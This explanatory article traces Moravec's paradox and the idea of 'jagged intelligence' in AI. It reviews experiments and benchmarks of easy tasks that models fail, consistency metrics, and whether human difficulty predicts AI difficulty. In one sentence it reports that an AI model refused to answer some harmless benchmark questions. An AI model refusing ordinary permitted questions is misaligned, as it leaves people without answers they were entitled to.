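# Moravec's paradox and jagged capability profiles: why AI systems that solve hard problems fail at easy ones

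## What do "Moravec's paradox" and "jagged intelligence" mean?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that it was easier to get computers to adult level on reasoning tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old child. It is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it this way in 1988. "Jagged intelligence" is a 2024 phrase for a related pattern in more recent AI, in which a system does expert work on one task but fails at another that most people find simple.

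Metz (2026) described a typical pair of results in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best high school mathematicians. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They advised him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

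People disagree about what such pairs show. On the uneven-profile view, failures at easy tasks are local gaps that further progress will close. AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's because developers build it from particular data and particular kinds of practice. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing." If this view is right, simple failures should become harder to find with each generation of models, including on tasks that no developer had in mind.

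On the missing-ability view, the same failures are signs that AI lacks a general ability that people have, such as learning a new task from little experience. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs puzzles to test for that ability, told Metz that AI "does not have general intelligence" but has "a lot of different skills." If that is right, developers can keep adding skills one at a time, but the system will still fail at tasks that nobody prepared it for and that an ordinary person could handle.

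Both views imply that chatbots will stop failing the car question, because a company that learns of a failure can train against it. Metz noted in April 2026 that many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were already gone. The disappearance of a famous example is therefore weak evidence for either side. Tasks that are easy for people and new to the model are a better test. An ability could also be absent today and still arrive through more of the same training, in which case the missing-ability view would have been right about the cause of the failures but wrong about how much it would take to fix them.

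### The original claim

The idea was circulating before Moravec wrote his sentence. In an early chapter on the history of artificial intelligence, Allen Newell, one of the field's pioneers, called it a "myth" (Newell, 1983). He traced the belief to a split among researchers between about 1955 and 1965. Engineers who described the mind with continuous quantities built machines to recognise letters, speech and images. Researchers who described it with symbols wrote programs to play games, prove theorems and solve puzzles. This second group became the AI community, and recognition seemed intellectually shallow to them. Newell wrote that this contrast led to the belief that higher reasoning was "relatively easy to automate" and that the abilities people share with other animals were very difficult to automate. By 1971 the two groups had grown so far apart that the International Joint Conference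 on Artificial Intelligence decided to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition.

Newell explained the belief by saying that each group had taken up the task its own tools suited best. If he was right, the belief owed a good deal to how researchers had divided up the work, though he did not show that it was false.

Marvin Minsky came to the idea by building a robot. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a short section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described Builder, a robot that he and Seymour Papert made at MIT in the late 1960s from a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer. Getting it to stack children's blocks took several years and hundreds of small programs, including ones to find the edges of the blocks, recognise the hand itself and check that each planned step had really happened. They even had to work out the rule that one should not take a block out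 of the tower to build it higher. Minsky concluded that many everyday problems are more complicated than the puzzles adults consider hard, and that people fail to notice because "we're least aware of what our minds do best." The rule about the blocks concerns planning and common sense more than eyesight, so Minsky's version of the idea already covered more than perception and movement.

Moravec (1988) gave the observation its best-known form in *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance out of computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. A decade earlier, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) had listed seeing, hearing, language and common-sense reasoning as the things computers did worst.

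The evidence for the claim is clearest in a later essay, *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), which describes what happened when laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only had to reason could keep pace with first-year university students, but even the best programs for controlling a robot needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. The gap remained two decades later. Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution, which has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than abstract thought.

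Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, put some of the blame on what researchers had chosen to call intelligence. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he wrote that early AI researchers had equated it with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, calculus and proving theorems. Telling a coffee cup from a chair or walking from the bedroom to the living room did not count, because children of four or five do these things without effort. Brooks had acted on this criticism in the 1980s, when he set out to build machines that would sense and act without reasoning.

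The slogan for the paradox comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard."

### How the claim grew

Moravec compared two kinds of ability. Pinker's line doesn't mention perception or movement, so on its own it reads as a claim about every task. Many later writers have used "Moravec's paradox" in this wider sense, though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

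Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) said in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a task's difficulty for humans "at best weakly correlates" with its difficulty for AI. For example, he wrote, people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph, whereas computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people on the photographs until the 2010s. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan criticized a stronger version of the claim, that whatever is hard for humans is easy for AI "and vice versa."

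If difficulty for AI were the reverse of difficulty for people, a forecaster could rank tasks by how hard people find them and reverse the list. If the two are only weakly correlated, the list is of little use in either order. Moravec's own sentence implies neither claim. Human difficulty could predict machine difficulty well among reasoning tasks and among physical tasks, and he would still be right as long as the physical tasks as a group were harder for machines.

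*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a short blog post, argues that today's usage is not very close to what Moravec probably meant. Narayanan's objection is more basic. He argues that nobody has tested the general version of the paradox and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Newell made a similar complaint in 1983.

The exact wording also matters because Moravec's 1978 list of the things computers did worst included language, and fluent writing is now one of their greatest strengths. The skills that come naturally to people are a less stable guide to machine weakness than they seemed at the time.

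### The jagged frontier

The word "jagged" entered the discussion through research on office work. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, reported an experiment that they had first circulated as a working paper in September 2023. By "frontier" they meant the edge of what AI could usefully do for a knowledge worker. Inside it, using AI improves a person's work; outside it, using AI makes the work worse. They called the edge jagged because tasks that look equally hard to the worker can lie on opposite sides of it. (A "frontier model" is something else: one of the most capable AI models available at a given time.)

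The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each first did a task without AI to establish a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's most capable language model), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing good prompts.

Of them, 385 worked through 18 subtasks of a product launch, such as inventing a shoe for a neglected market, dividing the customers into groups and drafting a press release. The other 373 had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet looked complete but pointed to the wrong brand. The right answer depended on details in the notes from interviews with company insiders.

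| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe launch: subtasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe launch: minutes to reach the last subtask | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe launch, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked 25.1% faster on average, and graders rated their work about a third better. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants in the lower half at baseline improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the upper half. On the brand case, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points. Those given the introduction to prompting did worst, although the gap between them and the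 other GPT-4 users is only marginally significant. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even among the wrong ones.

These figures are dated because they describe GPT-4 in April 2023. They also support a narrower conclusion than the metaphor does. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the tasks in advance and picked the brand case because GPT-4 would struggle with it. The experiment shows that two realistic tasks from one profession could lie on opposite sides of the line, and that capable people often did not notice which side they were on. It cannot show how jagged the line was overall, because that would require a sample of tasks chosen without regard to how the AI performs. It also measured the work of people using AI, not the ability of the AI alone.

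### Karpathy's phrase and its spread

On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, applied the adjective to intelligence rather than to the frontier. He posted "Jagged Intelligence" as his term for the fact that the best language models could solve complex maths problems and yet "struggle with some very dumb problems." His example was a model that wrongly answered which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the consultant experiment, replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before. O'Toole (2026), who documented the exchange in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, thinks the paper probably inspired the phrase.

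The rest of the post, which survives in copies such as *Jagged Intelligence*, has more examples of the same kind: senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and a count of two for the letter "r" in "barrier". This seemed strange to Karpathy because in people, as Metz quotes him, knowledge and problem-solving abilities "are all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. It is safe to assume that a person with an olympiad medal can compare two decimals, but not that a language model that solves olympiad problems can.

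None of these tasks requires a body. Comparing 9.11 with 9.9 and solving an olympiad problem are both mathematics, and Moravec's 1988 sentence gives no reason to expect a machine to fail the first and manage the second. Jagged intelligence therefore covers unevenness within purely mental work, which Moravec's paradox did not address. It is also harder to disprove. Moravec said which kind of task would be hard and offered a reason, so robots could in principle prove him wrong. Karpathy said only that some things work and some fail, and that "it's not always obvious which is which." This is a safer description, but it predicts very little because almost any profile that differs from the human one will fit.

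The phrase still spread quickly. In 2025 the software company Salesforce used it to introduce a set of deliberately easy questions. At least 10% of high school students should be able to solve each one, and most were easier than that. One question in Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence* changes the old riddle of the man who must ferry a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river by giving him a boat with room for all three. Two leading models of the time gave the usual sequence of crossings anyway. Karpathy, in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), thought that he and probably the rest of the industry began to get an intuitive sense of the "shape" of this intelligence in 2025. In April 2026 Metz described the term as widely used among the people who build AI and study its effects.

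Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind have since proposed a definition of jaggedness relative to people, in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. Because individual humans are uneven too, they compare models with the average over a population. A model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human pattern, even if it is worse than people by the same margin at everything. Jaggedness in this sense is separate from overall ability.

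### How developers train and score a language model

Most of the systems in this debate are language models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model over huge amounts of text, have it predict each next piece, and adjust the numbers to make the actual next piece more likely. The model picks up grammar, facts and considerable skill at whatever people write about, but less of what they seldom write down. Metz points out that the internet holds comparatively little information about the physical world.

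In reinforcement learning, the model practises by attempting a problem many times, and developers adjust it so that the approaches that score well become more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or code that must pass a test. Karpathy attributed most of the progress of 2025 to longer runs of this training on models of roughly unchanged size. It also let developers get better answers by having a model produce more intermediate working before it replies, which is known as test-time reasoning. The method suits some subjects much better than others. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* contrasts code and maths with writing and consulting, which have no clean measure to train against.

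A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that are correct. Because it is an average, a score of 90% could mean that the model missed the hardest tenth of the questions, as a good student might, or a scattering of trivial ones. It also doesn't measure how consistently the model answers any one question. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a simple question correctly on each of ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct (pass@k, with k equal to ten) is almost 100%, while the chance that all ten are correct (pass^k) is about 35%. One success may be enough on an olympiad problem, but pass^k is the fairer comparison with people on whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, because most adults would get it right every time.

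## Which easy tasks do the best models still fail, and how often?

Most of the simple tasks that the best models still get wrong involve pictures. The models typically miscount objects that partly hide one another, misread where an arrow points, or misjudge the relative positions of objects. The most detailed figures come from *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. On tasks that take a person about a minute, the highest scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts. When it had to get 16 attempts right across four similar questions, its score fell to 92.4%.

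### How the exam was made

The researchers began with posts on X and Reddit showing elementary mistakes by newly released models. They sorted the mistakes into types, such as miscounting objects, misreading text in an image or accepting a false premise, and wrote new questions of each type. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign with letters in several colours.

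Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a frontier model's failure on it had to look absurd. In May and June 2026, the team asked each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, every candidate question four times. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This left 321 questions, which they call seeds.

They then wrote four variants of each seed by changing names, the order of clauses or the look of the picture. The answer could change, but the task had to stay equally hard. One variant related to the neon sign question shows words on a whiteboard and asks for the colour of each word's second consonant. Every variant also had to get at least one wrong answer, this time from a panel of seven models. The team dropped six seeds because it could not write four variants of each that met this requirement.

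The team then tested each of the remaining 315 seeds on four people who had never seen the question. They could use pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or AI. The team dropped 64 seeds that fewer than three of the four people had solved, along with their variants, and another 115 after an audit for ambiguous questions, unclear pictures and wrong reference answers. It then cut one variant from each remaining set, which left 136 "families" of one seed and three variants, or 544 prompts in all. Of the families, 79 include images and 57 are text only. The team published 28 families and kept the other 108 private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

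Choosing only questions that a model had gotten wrong makes it easier to tell the best models apart, because they would get nearly all of a random set of easy questions right. But it also means that the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in daily use. That rate is presumably lower.

The selection was milder than it sounds, though. One wrong answer in 20 was enough to keep a seed, and one of the five models was small and cheap. GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, still gets 84.5% of the final prompts right on single attempts. Of the 18 models in the main results, 16 came out after the questions were finished, so the researchers did not pick the questions from those models' mistakes.

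### Scoring for consistency

Each model answered every prompt six times, without search or other tools. Let *n* be the number of attempts (here six) and *c* the number that were correct. Then pass@1 is *c*/*n*. For the other two measures, imagine drawing *k* of the *n* answers at random:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

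The expression $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. Pass@k requires at least one of the *k* drawn answers to be right, and pass^k requires all of them to be right.

Suppose a model gets a prompt right five times out of six, so its pass@1 is 83%. There are 15 ways to draw four of the six answers. Every draw includes a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 draws leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 33%.

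The family versions cover four prompts at once. Family pass^4 multiplies the four prompts' pass^4 scores, which gives the chance that 16 answers, four to each prompt, are all correct. If the model in the example answered the other three prompts correctly every time, its family pass^4 would be 33%, even though 23 of its 24 answers were right. The exam's main score is the average family pass^4 over the 136 families.

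Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right. This test is very lenient, because a model gets full marks for a family if it solves one of the four prompts on three of its six attempts, even if it never solves the other three prompts. All 18 models score at least 98.5%, but these scores are little help in judging whether they can do every task in a family.

### How the models scored

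The table shows ten of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning setting that Kelly and colleagues tested. The last two columns give the stricter score separately for symbolic task families, such as arithmetic, sorting and editing strings of letters, and visual task families, such as counting objects and identifying colours.

| Model | Single attempts (pass@1) | All 16 right (family pass^4) | All 16 right: symbolic | All 16 right: visual |
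|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
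| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 87.1% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Small differences on single attempts grow when a model has to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts but by 29.4 points on family pass^4.

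Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon scored higher than its larger flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, although their margins of error (about six points either way) overlap. Claude Opus 5.5 lost some of its points by refusing to answer on 1.6% of attempts, which the exam counts as failures. Its score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0% if the researchers had counted refusals and other missing answers as correct.

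### Errors that repeat

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, its chance of getting 16 answers right in a row would be 0.978 to the 16th power, or about 70%. It actually scored 92.4%, so its errors must cluster on particular prompts.

Its other scores also suggest that it gets a given prompt either always right or always wrong. On individual prompts, it succeeds at least once in four attempts 97.9% of the time (pass@4) and all four times 97.5% of the time (pass^4), and both rates are almost identical to its pass@1. About 73 of its 3,264 answers were wrong, about as many as if it had failed 12 prompts on all six attempts.

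The other models are less predictable. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model never got right, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right. A user who asks again may notice an occasional mistake, but won't notice one that the model makes every time, because the answers will be consistent.

Failures mostly cluster on single prompts rather than whole families. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six attempts. So a model that miscounts the objects in one picture will usually count correctly in three similar pictures.

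Different models also tend to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 errors. The team's audit found that variant clear and its answer correct, but the human raters worked only on the seeds, so nobody has shown that people find the variants models fail most often easy.

Faulty questions would matter most for the top scores. Each family is worth about 0.7 percentage points, so GPT-6.2 Astra is only about ten families short of a perfect score, and two or three faulty questions would account for a noticeable part of that gap. The grading looks fairly sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, compared each answer with the reference answer. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible.

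### How people did

Individual human raters got 90.8% of the final seeds right, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% on the full set of prompts. The comparison is rough because the selection of questions lowered the models' scores and raised the human score. Every prompt was one that at least one model had failed. The researchers kept a seed only if at least three of its four raters had solved it, and then calculated the human score from those same answers, so it could not have been below 75%. Before this filtering, raters got 80.3% of the 315 seeds right.

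The human raters also worked under conditions where slips are likely. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, for instance, three of the four raters left one out or added one. A reviewer attributed all 50 wrong answers on the final seeds to rater mistakes rather than the wording of the question.

The exam didn't measure human consistency, since each rater answered a seed once and never saw the variants. If people made mistakes at random at the raters' error rate, they would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time, far less often than the best models. But human mistakes may cluster too, and a careful person may make hardly any. The exam therefore doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people on easy questions. There is clearer evidence that models and people fail on different questions, since the raters did best on the visual seeds, where the models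 do worst.

### What the errors look like

To sort the wrong answers by cause, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 read one failed response for each prompt that a model got wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon then repeated the sorting and chose the same cause in 84% of cases. By this count, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Mistakes about a position, direction or path in an image made up 31% of all wrong answers, and mistakes in counting objects made up 23%.

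In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by only one or had only one wrong element. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16% of the failures.

The 73% figure depends on the exam as well as the models. Images accompany 58% of the prompts, and a test with fewer images would have produced a smaller share of visual errors. The figure also pools all 18 models, and the six lowest scorers produced about two thirds of the wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1, an older Anthropic model, scored 46 points lower on families with images than on text-only ones, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8 points lower. Astra's 90.2% on the visual group was slightly above its 88.9% on reasoning and language, but the reasoning and language group has only 18 families, so failing two of them is enough to produce a score of 88.9%.

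In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. It gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed, or accepted a false premise. Leading models made the same mistake in 2025 on Salesforce's altered river-crossing puzzle, in which the boat had room for everything.

By contrast, small models now make most of the errors in carrying out simple procedures on text. The smallest and fastest models accounted for 111 of the 132 failures of this kind. In 42 of the 132, the response reached the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer.

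Most of the failed responses gave users no warning that the answer might be wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 found doubt or alternative answers in 19% of the failed responses it read, and the second judge found them in 13%. Anthropic's models hedged more often than the others, in 39% of their failed cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether hedging is a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

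### What more reasoning changes

Test-time reasoning helps much more on symbolic tasks than on visual ones. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from high to low cut its family pass^4 score from 97.5% to 55.1% on symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks.

Averaged over the 18 models, the higher reasoning setting added 28.5 points on tasks with strict rules about the form of the answer, and 26 points on reordering or editing strings of letters. It added 1.9 points on counting objects in images and 2 points on interpreting arrows and pointers. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, however, scored lower on visual tasks at its highest reasoning setting (47.9%) than at its low setting (62.1%).

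A likely reason is that a model can spell out a word letter by letter and check its work against the rule, whereas writing more text does not correct a misread image. The working can be very short. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 204 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer at its highest setting, where its overall family pass^4 was 92.4%. At its low setting, it averaged 14 tokens and scored 74.3%.

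So the same model can look reliable or unreliable on easy questions depending on a reasoning setting that many users never see. In the most extreme case, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8% with no reasoning, 36.6% at its low setting and 44.7% at its high one. When someone posts a screenshot of a silly mistake, readers can't tell from the model's name alone whether a few more seconds of reasoning would have prevented it.

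### Walking to the car wash

In the best-known easy question of 2026, which is text-only, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. It closely resembles the repair shop question that Anuradha Weeraman put to several chatbots. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes a model that recommended walking because starting the car and finding a parking spot would take longer. The model advised driving "only if you're already in the car and it's unsafe to walk."

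In February 2026, the software company Opper asked 53 models the question and made them choose between the two answers. According to the tester's own summary, felix089's *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, 11 models chose driving on a single run. The tester then ran every model ten more times, and only five of the 11 were consistently right. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. By the formula above, that gives it a pass@1 of 70% but a pass^4 of about 17%.

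Many people suspected that humans would fail the question too. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 10,000 people answered it through an online platform, with the same two options, and 71.5% correctly chose driving, a better result than 48 of the 53 models achieved. Anyone who picked an option without reading would have been right half the time, so the wrong answers may reflect inattention as much as misunderstanding.

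The models also had trouble with other questions of this kind. *BrainBench*, a set of common-sense questions published in March 2026, has a category in which a short distance can lead a model to overlook that an object has to come along. Eight models averaged 40% on it, which tied for the lowest score among the categories with known results. They averaged 75.8% on questions with a false premise that they should have rejected.

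Opper's later polls give mixed results, partly because the line-up of models changes. In *I want to wash my car*, a poll from June 2026 or earlier, 36 of 49 models chose walking. In another Opper poll, 22 models chose walking and 12 chose driving, while all six models on a panel that Opper ran chose driving. The models named in the two larger polls, such as GLM 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, are older than the leaders on Humanity's First Exam, so we can't tell from these polls how GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 would answer.

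Even a correct answer proves little now that the question is famous. Sonar Pro, one of the six models that chose driving, added that most AI models fail this "car wash test", so it evidently had access to discussion of the question.

On less famous trick questions, the best models now do nearly as well as people. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 written questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording, reports scores of 83.7% for people and 81.9% for Claude Fable. Only nine people took the test, so the two-point difference is weak evidence that people do better.

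## Does difficulty for people predict difficulty for AI?

Difficulty for people often predicts difficulty for AI, but mainly among tasks of the same kind. Models tend to make more mistakes on long sums than on short ones, as people do, and they fail more often at programming tasks that take human programmers longer. Across different kinds of tasks, the relationship is weaker, and its direction can depend on which tasks a researcher includes.

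In its general form, Moravec's paradox is the claim that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for AI. A weaker claim is that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. A third possibility is that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI, with exceptions such as the car wash question.

To choose between these claims, a researcher would pick tasks without regard to how AI does on them, measure how often people and models fail at each, and calculate the correlation between the two failure rates, which runs from −1 to 1. A clearly negative correlation would support reversal, and one near zero would mean that human difficulty doesn't help predict how a model will do. A positive correlation below 1 would fit the third claim.

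Striking examples can't establish whether difficulty for people predicts difficulty for AI, because they would be common even if the two tended to rise together. If their correlation were 0.5 and both followed a bell curve, a third of the tasks that are easier than average for people would still be harder than average for AI.

### Which tasks to count

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from January 2026, Narayanan argues that nobody has run such a test and that the paradox looks true because AI researchers concentrate on two of the four combinations of human and AI difficulty. Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing soccer, interest them because people show that the skill can be learned. Tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web, attract investment because they are useful. Programmers automate thousands of tasks that are easy for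 both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, but nobody discusses them. Tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, get little discussion because there is so little progress.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 of each combination, and that people remember only 10 of the tasks that are easy for both and 10 of those that are hard for both:

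| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 100, of which people remember 10 | 100 |
| Hard for people | 100 | 100, of which people remember 10 |

Let *a* and *d* be the numbers of tasks that are easy for both and hard for both, and *b* and *c* the numbers in the other two cells. The correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The correlation is zero for the full set and (10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110), or about −0.82, for the remembered tasks. Selection can also turn a positive correlation negative. With 200 tasks in each of the two cells where people and AI agree, and 100 in each of the others, the correlation is 0.33. If people remember a tenth of the tasks in the agreeing cells and all of the others, it becomes −0.67.

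Some evidence suggests that researchers' attention is uneven. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, sorted 15,934 papers on language models into 14 areas of ability. Reasoning and the meaning of language were each a direct subject of more than a fifth of the papers, while six areas each appeared in fewer than 2%. These counts show that some areas are neglected, but not that the tasks in them that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point to a more direct bias, which is that benchmark designers often pick questions because current models struggle with them.

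Narayanan's argument weakens the evidence that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for AI and vice versa, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of difficulty are uncorrelated. The correlation may not have a single true value, because there is no agreed list of all tasks. For example, counting every one-digit sum as a separate task would add many tasks that are easy for both people and AI, which would change the correlation.

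"Easy for AI" is also ambiguous, because it depends on the system. Narayanan lists tic-tac-toe as easy for both people and AI, and a short program can play it perfectly, but Karpathy's 2024 examples of jagged intelligence included language models making senseless moves in the game.

The group of problems that are hard for both people and AI also changes over time. In January 2026, it would have included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. That November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI. Kelly and colleagues cite the work among recent gains at the limits of what models can do.

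Undeciphered ancient scripts, which are among Narayanan's own examples of the group, could leave it in the same way if AI helped someone read one. Solving an old cipher would not count as deciphering a script, because a cipher usually disguises a language scholars already know, while the language behind an undeciphered script may be unknown. Stock prices, by contrast, might not become much more predictable with better AI, because traders who found a reliable way to predict them would act on it and change the prices.

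### Opposite results from different samples

Humanity's First Exam seems to support the claim that tasks harder for people are easier for AI. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 types of task by people's accuracy and by models' accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was −0.64. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest types for people and the hardest for models.

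But the exam's selection rules excluded tasks that are easy for both and tasks that are hard for both, which is the selection Narayanan describes. (They also excluded tasks that only people find hard.)

How the questions were selected may have contributed to the reversal. Models rarely fail simple text questions, so a text question written to make a model fail has to be fiddly, which makes it harder for people too. With pictures, a model can fail on something that is obvious to a person.

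The human scores also cover a narrow range, from 76% on mathematical and algorithmic questions to 84% on visual ones. They include questions that the researchers later dropped, but the model scores do not, so only the order of the task types can be compared. As on the final questions, nearly all the wrong human answers were the raters' own mistakes. One question, for instance, concerned a made-up event, and three of the four people who tried it answered with the name of a real treaty. Human difficulty on this exam was therefore largely the chance of a slip on something most people can do.

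*HUME* (2025), which also had 19 data points, found a positive correlation. Each data point was a combination of a task and a language, and human and model scores had a rank correlation of 0.52, so models tended to do well where people did. The tasks came from the evaluation of text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means, rather than from a search for elementary mistakes.

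Tests designed for children provide another sample of tasks that were not chosen because AI fails at them. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that process both images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, reasoning about other people's beliefs, completing visual patterns and mentally rotating shapes. Tasks that were harder for the children were generally harder for the models, and the agreement was closer for more capable models.

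The exceptions were large, however. All the models, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored close to chance on mental rotation but very well on vocabulary. With only six tasks, one unusual result can change the correlation substantially.

### Harder questions of the same type

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied difficulty within each type of task. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families thousands of questions of five types, with 15 wordings for each type. They also asked people how likely an average person was to fail, and used the answers to rate each question's difficulty for people from 0 to 100.

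| Task | What raised the difficulty score | An easier item | A harder item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | More digits to carry | 24427 + 7120 (35) | 47309068053 + 95464 (65) |
| Anagrams | More letters | "efe" (18) | "elmtweoascnednkg" (97) |
| Geography | Less well-known cities | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92) | Largest city within 39 km of Akil (almost 100) |
| Science | People's ratings of the question | What light does in a diamond (37) | Missing chemicals in a reaction (almost 100) |
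| Transforming information | Longer texts and bigger changes | Extracting the domain from an email address (39) | Shortening the talks in a conference schedule (55) |

Models gave fewer correct answers as the score rose, and the correlation was high in every case except the BLOOM models on addition. So within a type of task, people's expectations predicted well where a model would fail.

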